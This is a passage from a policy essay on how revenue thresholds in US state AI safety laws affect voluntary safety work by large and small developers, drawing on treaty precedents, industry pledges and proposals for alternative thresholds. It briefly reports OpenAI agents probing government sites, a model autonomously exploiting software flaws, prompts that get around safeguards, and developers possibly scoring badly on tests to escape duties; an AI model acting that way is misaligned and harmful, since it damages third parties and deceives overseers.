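The Montreal Protocol's grace period ended on a set date, and a country could lose it earlier by using too much of the controlled chemicals. The Kyoto Protocol listed the countries that had targets and left out South Korea, although it emitted more than France. The state AI laws fall between the two, because Minor's lighter duties end if its revenue passes the threshold, which may never happen.

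An expiry date on an exemption might not persuade a reluctant member to join. The Senate's 1997 resolution demanded limits in the same period, so a delay like the Montreal Protocol's would not have satisfied it. An expiry date is still useful because it limits how long the exemption can do harm. For AI, the exemption would have to expire much sooner than ten years. At the slowest rate of progress considered earlier, the compute needed to train a given model falls tenfold in about two years, so a ten-year grace period would be close to a permanent exemption.

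### A price for staying out

Countries outside the Montreal Protocol lost trade, and a nuclear operator that defied INPO risked trouble with the regulator, but firms outside Responsible Care lost little. Jennifer Nash, writing about trade associations' environmental codes, points out that a firm can benefit from an association's lobbying without joining.

A developer operating in California, New York or Illinois cannot legally opt out of the state's law, so this condition matters more for voluntary pacts and for developers abroad. If Major joined a pact to slow down and Minor did not, Minor would lose nothing and might gain Major's customers. The participation clauses discussed earlier would then release Major from its promise, but a trade ban goes further by making Minor worse off for refusing.

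A ban like Montreal's is harder to design for AI. Customs officers can stop a shipment of refrigerators, but customers can use a model over the internet, and anyone can copy one whose weights are public. Members could instead refuse to sell chips or computing time to outsiders. Barrett warns that trade restrictions strong enough to force countries into a climate treaty may lack credibility and legitimacy, and restrictions on chips and computing time may too. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often limit how trade associations can punish their members, so an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum might need a government to impose penalties.

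### Help for those with the least money

The Montreal fund paid poorer countries for the added cost of duties they had accepted. Kyoto's supporters, led by the European Union, also pledged $410 million a year from 2001 to help developing countries obtain technology, but those countries had no targets to meet. Money was available under both treaties, so money alone does not explain why Montreal did better.

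Responsible Care also helped its members, running workshops on good practice and offering assistance to those that fell behind. The help did not depend on showing results, and members improved no faster than outsiders. These cases suggest tying help to a duty that someone can verify. The state laws give Minor neither a full set of duties nor help in meeting them.

A fund for AI developers could likewise pay only for compliance, such as an outside test of Minor's model. Like the direct help discussed earlier, this support would be hard for Minor to divert into competing with Major. Major might still object to paying for a rival's tests, but public money would avoid that objection.

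### Damage from one member's accident

The Bhopal disaster hurt the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with Union Carbide, and the Three Mile Island accident threatened every nuclear operator. Lenox (2004) observes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. This gives companies a reason to set up a common program, and the largest and best-known ones have the strongest reason to join.

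Both industries faced this danger, but only INPO seems to have changed its members' behavior much. King and Lenox suggest that the chemical companies were protecting their common reputation, which a trade association can improve through publicity without reducing pollution. A fear of shared blame may therefore lead AI developers to publish safety promises without making them keep those promises.

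Blame for an incident may also fall unevenly. If someone used Minor's model in a serious cyberattack, legislators might restrict every developer, including Major. But some of Minor's customers might switch to Major, which could gain from the incident. Major has more reason to help Minor avoid an incident if it expects a public reaction against AI in general than if it expects people to blame Minor alone.

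### How laboratories differ from countries and factories

The Montreal Protocol gave its grace period to countries that used little of the harmful chemicals. Minor used as much compute as Major, so exempting it because of its low revenue is more like exempting a country that used large amounts of CFCs because its people are poor. The protocol therefore does not directly support a long exemption for Minor, though it does support lighter duties for developers whose models pose less danger.

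A start-up that delays its only product may also go out of business, whereas a country that falls behind does not. A costly common duty is therefore harder for Minor to accept than it was for a country with other industries to rely on.

Competition is the largest difference from the nuclear industry. One nuclear operator could explain a near-accident to another without losing customers to it, but if Major shares what it learned from a failed test, Minor may use the information to release a competing model sooner. INPO's record is therefore a better guide to sharing information about incidents, which reveals few trade secrets, than to joint restraint, where a rival can profit while Major waits.

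## What AI developers of different sizes have contributed

Large AI developers have published more voluntary safety work than small ones. But the gap existed before any of the state laws took effect, and several very large companies have done less than some start-ups. In 2026 the leading developers openly made some of their promises conditional on what competitors do.

Placing real companies in the laws' tiers takes guesswork, because developers seldom disclose how much compute they use. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, counted only three models above California's thresholds, from developers such as OpenAI and xAI. The count is undated and may be based on a draft of SB 53, because the centre mentions a power for the attorney general to redefine "large developer" that is not in the final act. No company is publicly known to match Minor exactly. Most of the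 small companies discussed here have probably trained weaker models than Minor's, so they are imperfect substitutes for it.

### The frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each promising to publish a safety framework. More organizations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reports a total of 20 signatories, 12 of which had published a framework by December 2025. An earlier METR list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names the rest. The grouping by size below is approximate and is not METR's.

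| Signatories | Published a framework | Had not by December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large companies | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Samsung |
| Start-ups | Cohere, Magic | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu |
| State-linked organizations in Abu Dhabi | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |

IBM summarized its existing rules and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks.

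Nine of the 11 large companies kept the promise to publish a framework, compared with two of the seven start-ups. If size made no difference, a gap at least this large in favor of the large companies would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The result is fragile, because one more framework from a start-up would raise that figure to 12%. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not published a framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

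A company's size today can also differ from its size when it contributed. METR's *Published company policies* dates Anthropic's first framework to September 2023. Anthropic was then a start-up with revenue far below $500 million and much less money than Google, and it had no legal duty to publish a framework.

METR also checked the 12 frameworks for nine elements, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and conditions for halting development. Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI included all nine, and Amazon included eight. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, included seven, more than xAI with six or Nvidia with five. Naver included five and Cohere four.

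A framework can include an element without handling it well. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the same number of frameworks and found that a company adopting the best practice of every peer would score only 54%. That is three times the median, which implies a median of about 18%. Small developers could close much of the gap by copying their peers' practices, and METR offers an example framework written for developers behind the frontier. The cost of drafting a basic framework therefore doesn't fully explain why five start-ups published nothing, though the cost of implementing one might.

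### Who signed the European code

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The act's duties also apply to companies that refuse to sign, so signing is not a purely voluntary contribution. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty.

*Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (Euronews, August 1, 2025) reported 26 early signatories to the code. In September 2026 the Commission listed 21, plus xAI, which had signed only one chapter, and gave no reason for the lower number. Eight of the 21 are large companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Fastweb, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and ServiceNow. The other 13 are mostly small AI firms, many of them European.

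Small companies therefore make up most of the list, but their signing is weak evidence of safety work, because the chapter on safety and security applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Most of the small signatories have no such model, so in practice they accepted the chapters on transparency and copyright.

The best-known refusal to sign the EU's code of practice came from Meta, which has more money than almost any company that signed. xAI signed only one of the code's three chapters, the one on safety. Neither decision looks like a reaction to a rival having lighter duties, since European law gives small developers almost no relief. Mistral signed the whole code but had no published safety framework in June 2026.

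The signatories also coordinate with the Commission. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*, reports that a task force on carrying out the code first met in January 2026, with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others as members. The effect of their participation on safety work is not yet visible.

### Information shared among six companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum had announced no further members by September 2026. All six members are large, and the Forum notes that each has a safety framework.

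In March 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. A vulnerability might be a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. The Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that the arrangement is working. The Future of Life Institute points out that the Forum did not say which members had shared what, so outsiders can't tell whether all six contribute or some free-ride.

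The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), told a hearing in June that the Forum publishes some findings on its website and shares others through a private channel. A company in Minor's position would see only the website. Suppose Major discovered a trick that defeats the safeguards on both its own model and Minor's. Google would learn of it through the private channel, but Minor might not, and attackers would then have an easy target. Protection against misuse depends on the weakest developer, so a group of the strongest ones leaves out those who most need the warning. xAI is not a member either, so size alone doesn't determine membership.

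Some developers publish reports on misuse, which anyone can read. The Future of Life Institute lists nine by OpenAI between February 2024 and February 2026, three by Anthropic in 2025 and one by Google. It found none from xAI or Mistral. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of an incident. California law now requires OpenAI to report the most serious incidents, but its misuse reports remain voluntary.

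### Scores on the White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, on subjects such as testing models and protecting their weights. Seven companies signed in July and eight in September. Apple became the sixteenth company to sign in July 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator by looking for evidence, published by the company before the end of 2024, that it had done what it promised. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

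| Group | Companies | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All signatories | 16 | 53.3% |
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |
| Frontier Model Forum members | 6 | 74.4% |
| Not members | 10 | 40.7% |

Early signatories and Forum members both scored higher on average, but the two groups are nearly the same. The early signatories, who signed in July, were the Forum's six members and Inflection, a start-up that scored 36.7%.

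The scores of companies outside the Forum are a better test of whether size matters. Adobe, Apple, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir and Salesforce, all large, averaged about 42%. Four younger private companies, Cohere, Inflection, Scale AI and Stability AI, averaged about 38%. (The first average uses a score of 50% for Adobe, which the paper's group averages imply, although its text gives 36.7%.) The difference is small, and Apple, the richest of the ten, had the lowest score. Building leading models, or belonging to the Forum, seems to matter more than revenue.

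The scoring method affects these figures. Companies that make no audio or image models automatically satisfied the four indicators on watermarking, which added 13 points to their scores. Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit only for what they had disclosed. A start-up may test its models carefully but have no one to write up the results, so the scores measure disclosure better than safety.

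Companies disclosed least about the security of model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.) Some companies may protect their weights well without disclosing how, since describing a defense can help a thief. The low scores still matter when shared safety depends on the weakest contributor, because outsiders cannot tell which developer that is.

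Nobody has repeated this scoring for 2025 or 2026. The Future of Life Institute's grades are more recent but are based on different questions, so comparing the two would not show whether any company improved.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic changed its safety framework in February 2026. Earlier versions committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The Future of Life Institute says the new version also turned some binding commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow if other developers do not.

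Other large developers have done much the same. The institute's reviewers found that OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their promises to pause. The Midas Project, which tracks changes to corporate safety policies, argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies tend not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model. It cites OpenAI's February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex, and says the model's cybersecurity rating should have triggered further safeguards under OpenAI's own framework.

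The Frontier Model Forum describes one way that a careless rival can lower a careful company's standards. A developer can measure a new model's risk against a fixed point in the past, or count only what the model adds to existing risks. The Forum warns that a fixed baseline could handicap a developer if others are less strict, and that counting only added risk can let overall risk rise gradually.

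Suppose Major will not release a model that raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack by more than 2 percentage points. Its new model would raise the chance by 5 points if no similar models existed, so Major would add safeguards. Now suppose Minor has already released an equally capable model with weak safeguards. Attackers can use that one, so Major's model might add only 1 point even without safeguards. Under the second method, Major may then release it without them. Minor's lighter duties would have reduced Major's safety work without causing any resentment. The laboratory experiments did not test this effect.

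The evidence for this route is mostly in the wording of policies. The rivals that large developers worry about seem to be other large developers, which all have the heavier duties too. Anthropic's new condition concerns its lead over any competitor, regardless of the competitor's revenue. An equal duty on small developers would remove the problem only if a small developer were close enough to the front for large developers to worry about it.

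Large developers have also slowed their own work unilaterally. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of OpenAI's training in August 2026, and the Associated Press article *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reports another pause in September. Both followed incidents involving OpenAI's own agents. A company has its own reasons to stop a system that is breaking into other people's computers, so these pauses are weak evidence that it would slow down to reduce a risk it shares with everyone.

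In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development. The Future of Life Institute notes that neither offered to go first, and that both wanted well-resourced companies in several countries to stop together under terms that outsiders could verify. This condition resembles the minimum participation clause discussed earlier, but nobody has defined how many companies must join or what would start and end the pause.

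### The September pledges and what followed

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same, and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the essay.

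OpenAI's response fits the behavior of the conditional cooperators in the laboratory experiments, who contribute when others do. It also suggests that a leader can raise a rival's contribution by acting first, at least when the burden is modest. Anthropic acted first on the evaluators but left the slowdown, which would be a far greater burden, to joint action.

Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers controls, audits and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). All six signatories are large, whereas the White House commitments of 2023 went from seven signatories to 15 within two months and came to include start-ups such as Cohere and Stability AI.

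As of early November 2026, no smaller developer is publicly known to have matched the pledge on evaluators or joined the accord. This does not show that they refused. The government may not have invited small companies, and an evaluator working inside the company is a much larger burden for a company of 50 people than for one of several thousand. But there is no evidence yet that small developers will follow the example of large ones.

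In October the debate moved to legislation. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would turn its September pledge on evaluators into a duty for its main competitors and leave out most small developers. In California, too, which companies to cover is still under discussion. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published on November 10 (Ziosi et al., 2026), lists that choice among the early decisions in carrying out SB 53.

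### How far open models trail the leaders

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot withdraw it or stop users from removing its safeguards. As with other followers, light duties on the developer matter little only while its model is far less capable than the leading ones.

Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into one index, gave the leading closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, a score of 58 in September 2026. The best open-weight model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 46.3 by Xiaomi's account, ahead of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44 (SiliconANGLE, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, 2026). MiMo's score was about 80% of Claude's. This gap in points cannot be converted into months of delay, and a developer can be further behind, or less far behind, in a dangerous skill than on general tests.

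In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos model could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Under the earlier estimates of how quickly training becomes more efficient, a tenfold gap in compute closes in seven months to about two years. If open models took a similar time to reach Mythos's level, they would get there between November 2026 and the spring of 2028. After that, careful safeguards at the leading companies would do little to keep this capability from attackers.

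Developers of open models can be large companies. Xiaomi sells phones and cars and has far more than $500 million in revenue. If it trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, it would fall into the heavier tier under California's definition, though the state would struggle to enforce the law against a company in China. Raising the duties of American start-ups would not change what Xiaomi does, so the lag supports international agreement at least as much as it supports moving the revenue threshold.

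According to the Future of Life Institute, Chinese law requires developers to remove unlawful content, retrain the affected models and report incidents to the authorities, but these rules are not aimed at catastrophic risks. The institute also cautions that Chinese companies often follow draft rules and official guidance where American companies would make a public promise. Counting public promises may therefore understate how careful Chinese companies are.

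### Whether size explains the differences

The Future of Life Institute, which wants superintelligence banned, asked seven outside experts to grade nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Developer | Score | Seoul framework | European code | Forum member |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Published | Signed | Yes |
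| OpenAI | 2.28 | Published | Signed | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Published | Signed | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | Published | Refused | Yes |
| xAI | 0.65 | Published | Safety chapter only | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Promised, not published | Signed | No |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Promised, not published | No public stance | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | Did not sign | No public stance | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Did not sign | No public stance | No |

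The three smallest companies, Mistral, Z.ai and DeepSeek, average 0.56, while the six larger ones average 1.63. This gap does not by itself show that small developers contribute less because the law lets them.

Comparing companies from the same country weakens that conclusion. Alibaba is many times larger than Z.ai, which is also Chinese, but their scores are almost equal. Z.ai, unlike Alibaba, answered the institute's survey, and its chief executive was the only head of any of the nine companies to sign the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. The American companies are all large, but their scores range from 0.65 to 2.66, a spread nearly twice the gap between the two averages.

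Besides staff and public exposure, large developers differ from small ones in model capability and age. The larger American developers have the most capable models, so they have more dangerous capabilities to test for and report. A company founded in 2025 has had little time to build a safety team or publish anything. Mistral and DeepSeek were founded in 2023, two years after Anthropic and eight after OpenAI. With nine companies, no statistical method can separate all of these influences.

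The timing is harder to reconcile with a legal cause. METR had already found 12 published frameworks in December 2025, the month before California's law took effect, so the law could have created the gap only if developers acted in anticipation of it. Large developers may have done so. The institute observes that five of them published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

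The institute's two latest editions came before and after that January, so they allow a crude comparison. Among the five American developers, Meta's grade rose, xAI's fell, and Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's did not change. The institute gives OpenAI's new grade as C in one place and C+ in another, so it either fell slightly or did not change. The California law barely applies to the three Chinese developers, two of which received lower grades while the third's stayed the same. If the law made a large difference to covered companies in its first five months, the effect does not show in these grades. The institute also added two indicators and a new reviewer between the editions, so small changes mean little.

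Competition is a simpler explanation than the act for Anthropic's retreat on pausing, because the change concerned Anthropic's competitors and OpenAI had already added a similar provision to its framework in 2025. But the act may have made vague wording more attractive. Anthropic made the change less than two months after the act began to apply, and a large developer can now owe a penalty for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less.

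### What a company crossing the line would show

A better test would be to follow a developer as its revenue passed $500 million, because its legal duties would grow while its model, founders and country stayed the same. Researchers would record its safety work for a few years before and after the change, subtract the work the law requires, and compare the rest with that of a similar developer whose revenue stayed below $500 million.

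| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crossing company, total safety work | 12 | 20 |
| Of which required | 0 | 10 |
| Of which voluntary | 12 | 10 |
| Similar company below the line, all voluntary | 12 | 15 |

The crossing company's voluntary work fell by 2, while the similar company's grew by 3 in the same period, perhaps because customers began to ask for more testing. Without the duty, the crossing company would probably have reached 15 as well. The drop of 2 therefore understates the effect of the duty, which crowded out 5 units of voluntary work, or half of what it required. The duty still raised the company's total from 15 to 20.

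No study has yet followed a developer through a change of tier. California uses the previous year's revenue, so growth during 2026 can first move a company into the tier with heavier duties on January 1, 2027. Before then, only a merger or a high-revenue company's first large training run could change a developer's tier.

The first cases will be hard to interpret. New York's law and most of Illinois's also start in January 2027, so a company that crosses the threshold then will gain duties in three states at once, while its comparison company gains lighter ones in two. A fast-growing developer will also expect to cross the threshold and may hire safety staff a year early, which would make the change at the threshold look too small. And a company whose revenue has tripled will have changed in other ways besides its legal duties.

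A developer's safety commitments can change a lot as it grows, even without a legal threshold. When Anthropic's revenue was far below $500 million, it promised to pause unilaterally, and it dropped that promise after its revenue had grown to many times that amount. Anthropic passed $500 million before California had a law, so the change can't be used to measure the effect of heavier duties. If the same sequence occurred in 2028, a researcher might easily attribute the change to the law.

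The comparison also needs records from before a developer crosses the threshold, and hardly anyone is keeping them for small developers. Wang and colleagues' evidence ends in 2024, and METR's comparison covers only companies that have published a framework. The Future of Life Institute grades developers twice a year, but Mistral is the only small Western developer it includes.

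## Proposals for drawing the line differently

Researchers and policy analysts have proposed alternatives to the $500 million revenue line, based on a company's AI spending, how far its model trails the best ones, or what the model can do. Other proposals would change the duties on either side of the line, or give developers a reason to accept them. Three hypothetical developers show whom each proposal would reach. Minor is still a new laboratory with almost no revenue, but it now has generous investors. Veteran is a large software company that trained a frontier model two years ago and hasn't kept up since. Tailor, a firm of 40 people, adapts a model that another company has published.

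| | Veteran | Minor | Tailor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly revenue | $20 billion | Almost none | $30 million |
| Yearly spending on AI research | $200 million | $1.5 billion | $5 million |
| Age of its model | Two years | New | New version of another firm's model |
| Its own training compute | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Position under the state laws | Upper tier | Lower tier | Not covered |

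The state laws therefore demand a safety framework for Veteran's aging model but not for Minor's new one.

### Matching the line to its purpose

Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds into four types, according to whether they measure the developer, the cost of the model, the model's own properties or its effect on the public. They recommend choosing the type that fits the law's purpose. Headcount or revenue suits a law meant to protect start-ups, while test results suit a law meant to prevent misuse. California has both aims, and they conflict in the case of Minor, a start-up with a model that someone could misuse.

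Thresholds differ in when a developer can tell whether it is covered, how hard the quantity is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. Compute can be known earlier than test results, which are available only once a model exists, and user numbers, which are available only after release. A duty to handle training data carefully can't depend on the number of users, because training is over before that number is known. Outside checks matter because experience with an earlier AI rule in New York suggests that few companies may comply if each decides for itself whether a rule covers it.

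The European Union's Digital Services Act uses a threshold based on users, placing extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A similar threshold for AI might cover Veteran, if enough people use the model through its software, but would leave out Minor until it had customers. This would suit harms that grow with use, but it would not address the theft of an unreleased model. A developer near the threshold could also publish its model's weights and then truthfully say that it could no longer count its users.

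### A line based on AI spending

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies rather than models. Its sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only illustrative. This threshold would add Minor to the regulated developers and remove Veteran and Tailor.

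Part of the case for drawing the line differently is that compute is getting harder to define. Suppose a company trains a covered model, uses it to discover a more efficient design, and then uses that design to train a second model below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the second model counts. They would also have to decide whether a model that keeps learning after release is still in training. States could answer differently, so the same model might be covered in one and exempt in another.

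The other part concerns risks that don't come from any single model. An employee might sabotage a company's security systems, or a spy might steal a training method and use it to build a powerful model elsewhere. A company-wide duty can address these risks without anyone having to assign them to a particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a hybrid, in which training one model above 10^26 FLOP would bring all of the developer's risky activities under the law.

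A developer could avoid a spending line more cheaply than a revenue line. Turning away customers loses profit, whereas cutting research saves money now and loses only what the research would have brought in later. The last few million dollars of research are probably worth little more than they cost, so a developer might cut $10 million to escape a duty costing $5 million. Minor, which spends $1.5 billion, would have to cut a third of its program to do the same. The sample definition might also count training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. If so, a developer spending $999 million would have a reason to skip some safety work, as would one close to a compute threshold.

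To the objection that companies could divide their spending among affiliates, Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and that with so few frontier developers the maneuver would be obvious. They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well below the line. They concede that they have no very good solution, but expect the leading companies to need their own rules in any case.

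The California report's caution about developer-level thresholds applies only partly to a test of AI spending. Bommasani and colleagues worried that general measures of size would cover established companies that were merely exploring AI, and a spending test leaves most of those out. The test would still miss a company like DeepSeek if that company built a dangerous model cheaply.

### A line that moves with the frontier

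*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. The paper uses this definition to identify the developers that outside auditors should examine, but a legislature could also use it to assign duties. Minor would be covered. Veteran would stop being covered once its model was more than a year behind, even if it had changed nothing itself.

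Brundage and colleagues count a firm as a developer if it "significantly" extends a model's capabilities, whether by further training or by adding features such as the ability to use other software. Tailor wouldn't count if it only lightly fine-tuned the model, but it might if it turned the model into an agent that carries out long tasks. This definition is more likely to cover Tailor than the others considered here, but it would lead to arguments over what "significantly" means.

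The cutoff would also shift in odd ways with the pace of progress. Suppose the best model scored 50 a year ago and the best scores 58 today. A new model that scores 52 would be covered. If last year's best had scored 57, the same model would not be covered, though it would be no less dangerous. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a slowdown in progress would leave very few systems in scope, and that a general test can miss a specialized model with one dangerous skill. Separate thresholds for particular risks could catch such models. Brundage and colleagues also suggest letting expert regulators grant quick exemptions, which would spare harmless systems but give officials more discretion.

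A developer close to this line could avoid the duties by delaying its release. If its model were ten months behind, a three-month delay would exempt it. This does less harm than most ways of avoiding the duties, since the delay gives others more time to prepare. A developer could also try to score badly on the tests, which outsiders would find harder to detect than a delay.

A compute threshold can also move over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that the number of models above any fixed compute threshold will grow faster each year through 2028. A threshold set relative to the largest model at the time would capture roughly the same number of models each year, though the forecasts have wide margins of error. The last column below assumes that the largest training run used 10^27 FLOP.

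| Line, as a fraction of the largest model's compute | Models captured per year (median) | Line in FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About a third | 7 | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| A tenth | 15 | 10^26 |
| About a thirtieth | 21–22 | 3.2 × 10^25 |

Minor would be just below the highest of these lines and above the other two. It would have trouble aiming below the line, because it may not know how much compute its rivals are using.

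A compute threshold set relative to the largest models keeps the regulator's workload steady, but it rises as the leading developers train larger models. A law for studying the newest models needs a rising threshold, but a law against dangerous capabilities would need a falling one, because better methods let smaller developers reach any given capability with less compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would instead let regulators revise the threshold quickly, so it could move in either direction but would depend on their judgment.

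### Testing for dangerous capabilities

The most direct approach would give heavier duties to any developer whose model can do something dangerous. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already work this way. However, a legislature that adopted those companies' thresholds would be letting them decide when the heavier duties apply to them.

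Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a capability trigger would discourage developers from investigating their models and disclosing what they find. Suppose Minor thinks there is a 30% chance that a voluntary test will reveal a dangerous skill, and that the finding would bring duties costing $20 million. The trigger then adds $6 million to the expected cost of the test. It would therefore penalize the voluntary testing it depends on. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) similarly warns that if stricter rules apply only beyond a milestone, developers may hide their progress or race to pass the milestone.

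A compute filter removes part of this problem. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay written soon after the veto of SB 1047 in 2024, proposes that every developer above a compute threshold be required to test its model, and that only the results lead to restrictions. Minor could then no longer avoid the extra duties by not testing, but it could still test carelessly, so the scheme needs outside testers or at least fixed methods. If a generation of models turned out to be harmless, regulators would raise the threshold for the next one.

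The essay argues that the alternative, testing every new model, would ruin many start-ups and waste thousands of tests on models that obviously pose no such risk. A filter at 10^26 FLOP would require both Veteran and Minor to test. Tailor would be exempt unless the filter also counted the original developer's compute. If exempt, Tailor could take a model that had passed with its safeguards working and sell a version without them. Lawmakers could close this gap by attaching a duty to any model with a known dangerous skill, so that anyone who modified it had to recheck its safeguards.

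Critics doubt that compute will remain a useful filter. Caputo (2025) argues that rules built on ever larger pretraining runs weaken if developers stop relying on such runs. Pretraining is the first and traditionally the most expensive stage of training. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many leading models at coding and mathematics while probably using less than 10^26 FLOP. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing compute thresholds it surveys attaches a duty to the computing a model uses when it answers. Transformer proposes counting that computing as well, or requiring tests of any model about as capable as those above the threshold, though it concedes that the second option is "a bit of a fudge."

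The compute figures that developers report are also hard to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify them. Scientists also disagree about whether to use compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes one camp that supports well-designed thresholds, another that rejects them as poor signs of risk, and a third that would use them only alongside other measures. It suggests that a line based on both compute and test results might work better than one based on either alone. That seems right for Minor, because its large training run makes it easy to find and tests would show whether it needs heavier duties.

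### Heavier duties in steps

Lawmakers could increase duties gradually instead of moving the line. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, favors stricter requirements for models trained with more compute. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. They recommend the lowest as a baseline for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the second level, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the two highest levels.

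California's safety framework covers ten subjects, which a legislature could phase in two at a time, at revenues of $300, $400, $500, $600 and $700 million. Suppose each step costs $1 million a year, profit is 10% of revenue and a company grows by 5% a year. After the company passes $500 million, its profit would grow enough to cover that step in about five months, compared with two years if all ten subjects applied at once. Smaller steps therefore give slow-growing companies much less reason to stay below a threshold.

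Revenue steps alone would still leave Minor with no duties. A base step for everyone above 10^26 FLOP would fix this. It should include security, because Minor's protection against theft may determine how safe a shared capability is. Research duties can come in a later step, because Minor can use what others publish. However, each extra step adds another threshold for companies to dispute, and a base step that is too heavy would create what *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* calls a compliance moat, in which only large laboratories can afford to follow the rules.

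Some proposed international agreements restrict AI training in steps that end in a ban. Where the thresholds are set can matter more to a small developer than how many steps there are. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits. Two of these, by Miotti and by Aguirre, would license or monitor training above 10^25 FLOP and prohibit it above 10^27. Veteran and Minor would both fall between these limits. A stricter proposal by Scher would regulate runs from 10^22 FLOP and prohibit those above 10^24. It would also prohibit more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model, which would stop even Tailor.

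### Grace periods and duties that wait

A grace period would leave the burden unchanged but give a developer time to prepare after it crosses the line. State law already contains a short one, because the revenue test is based on the previous year. A longer period could also reduce the incentive to stay small. If the company growing at 5% a year faced the full $5 million cost starting two years after it crossed, its revenue would by then be about $551 million. Its profit after compliance would be $50.1 million, slightly more than the $50 million it would earn by stopping at the line.

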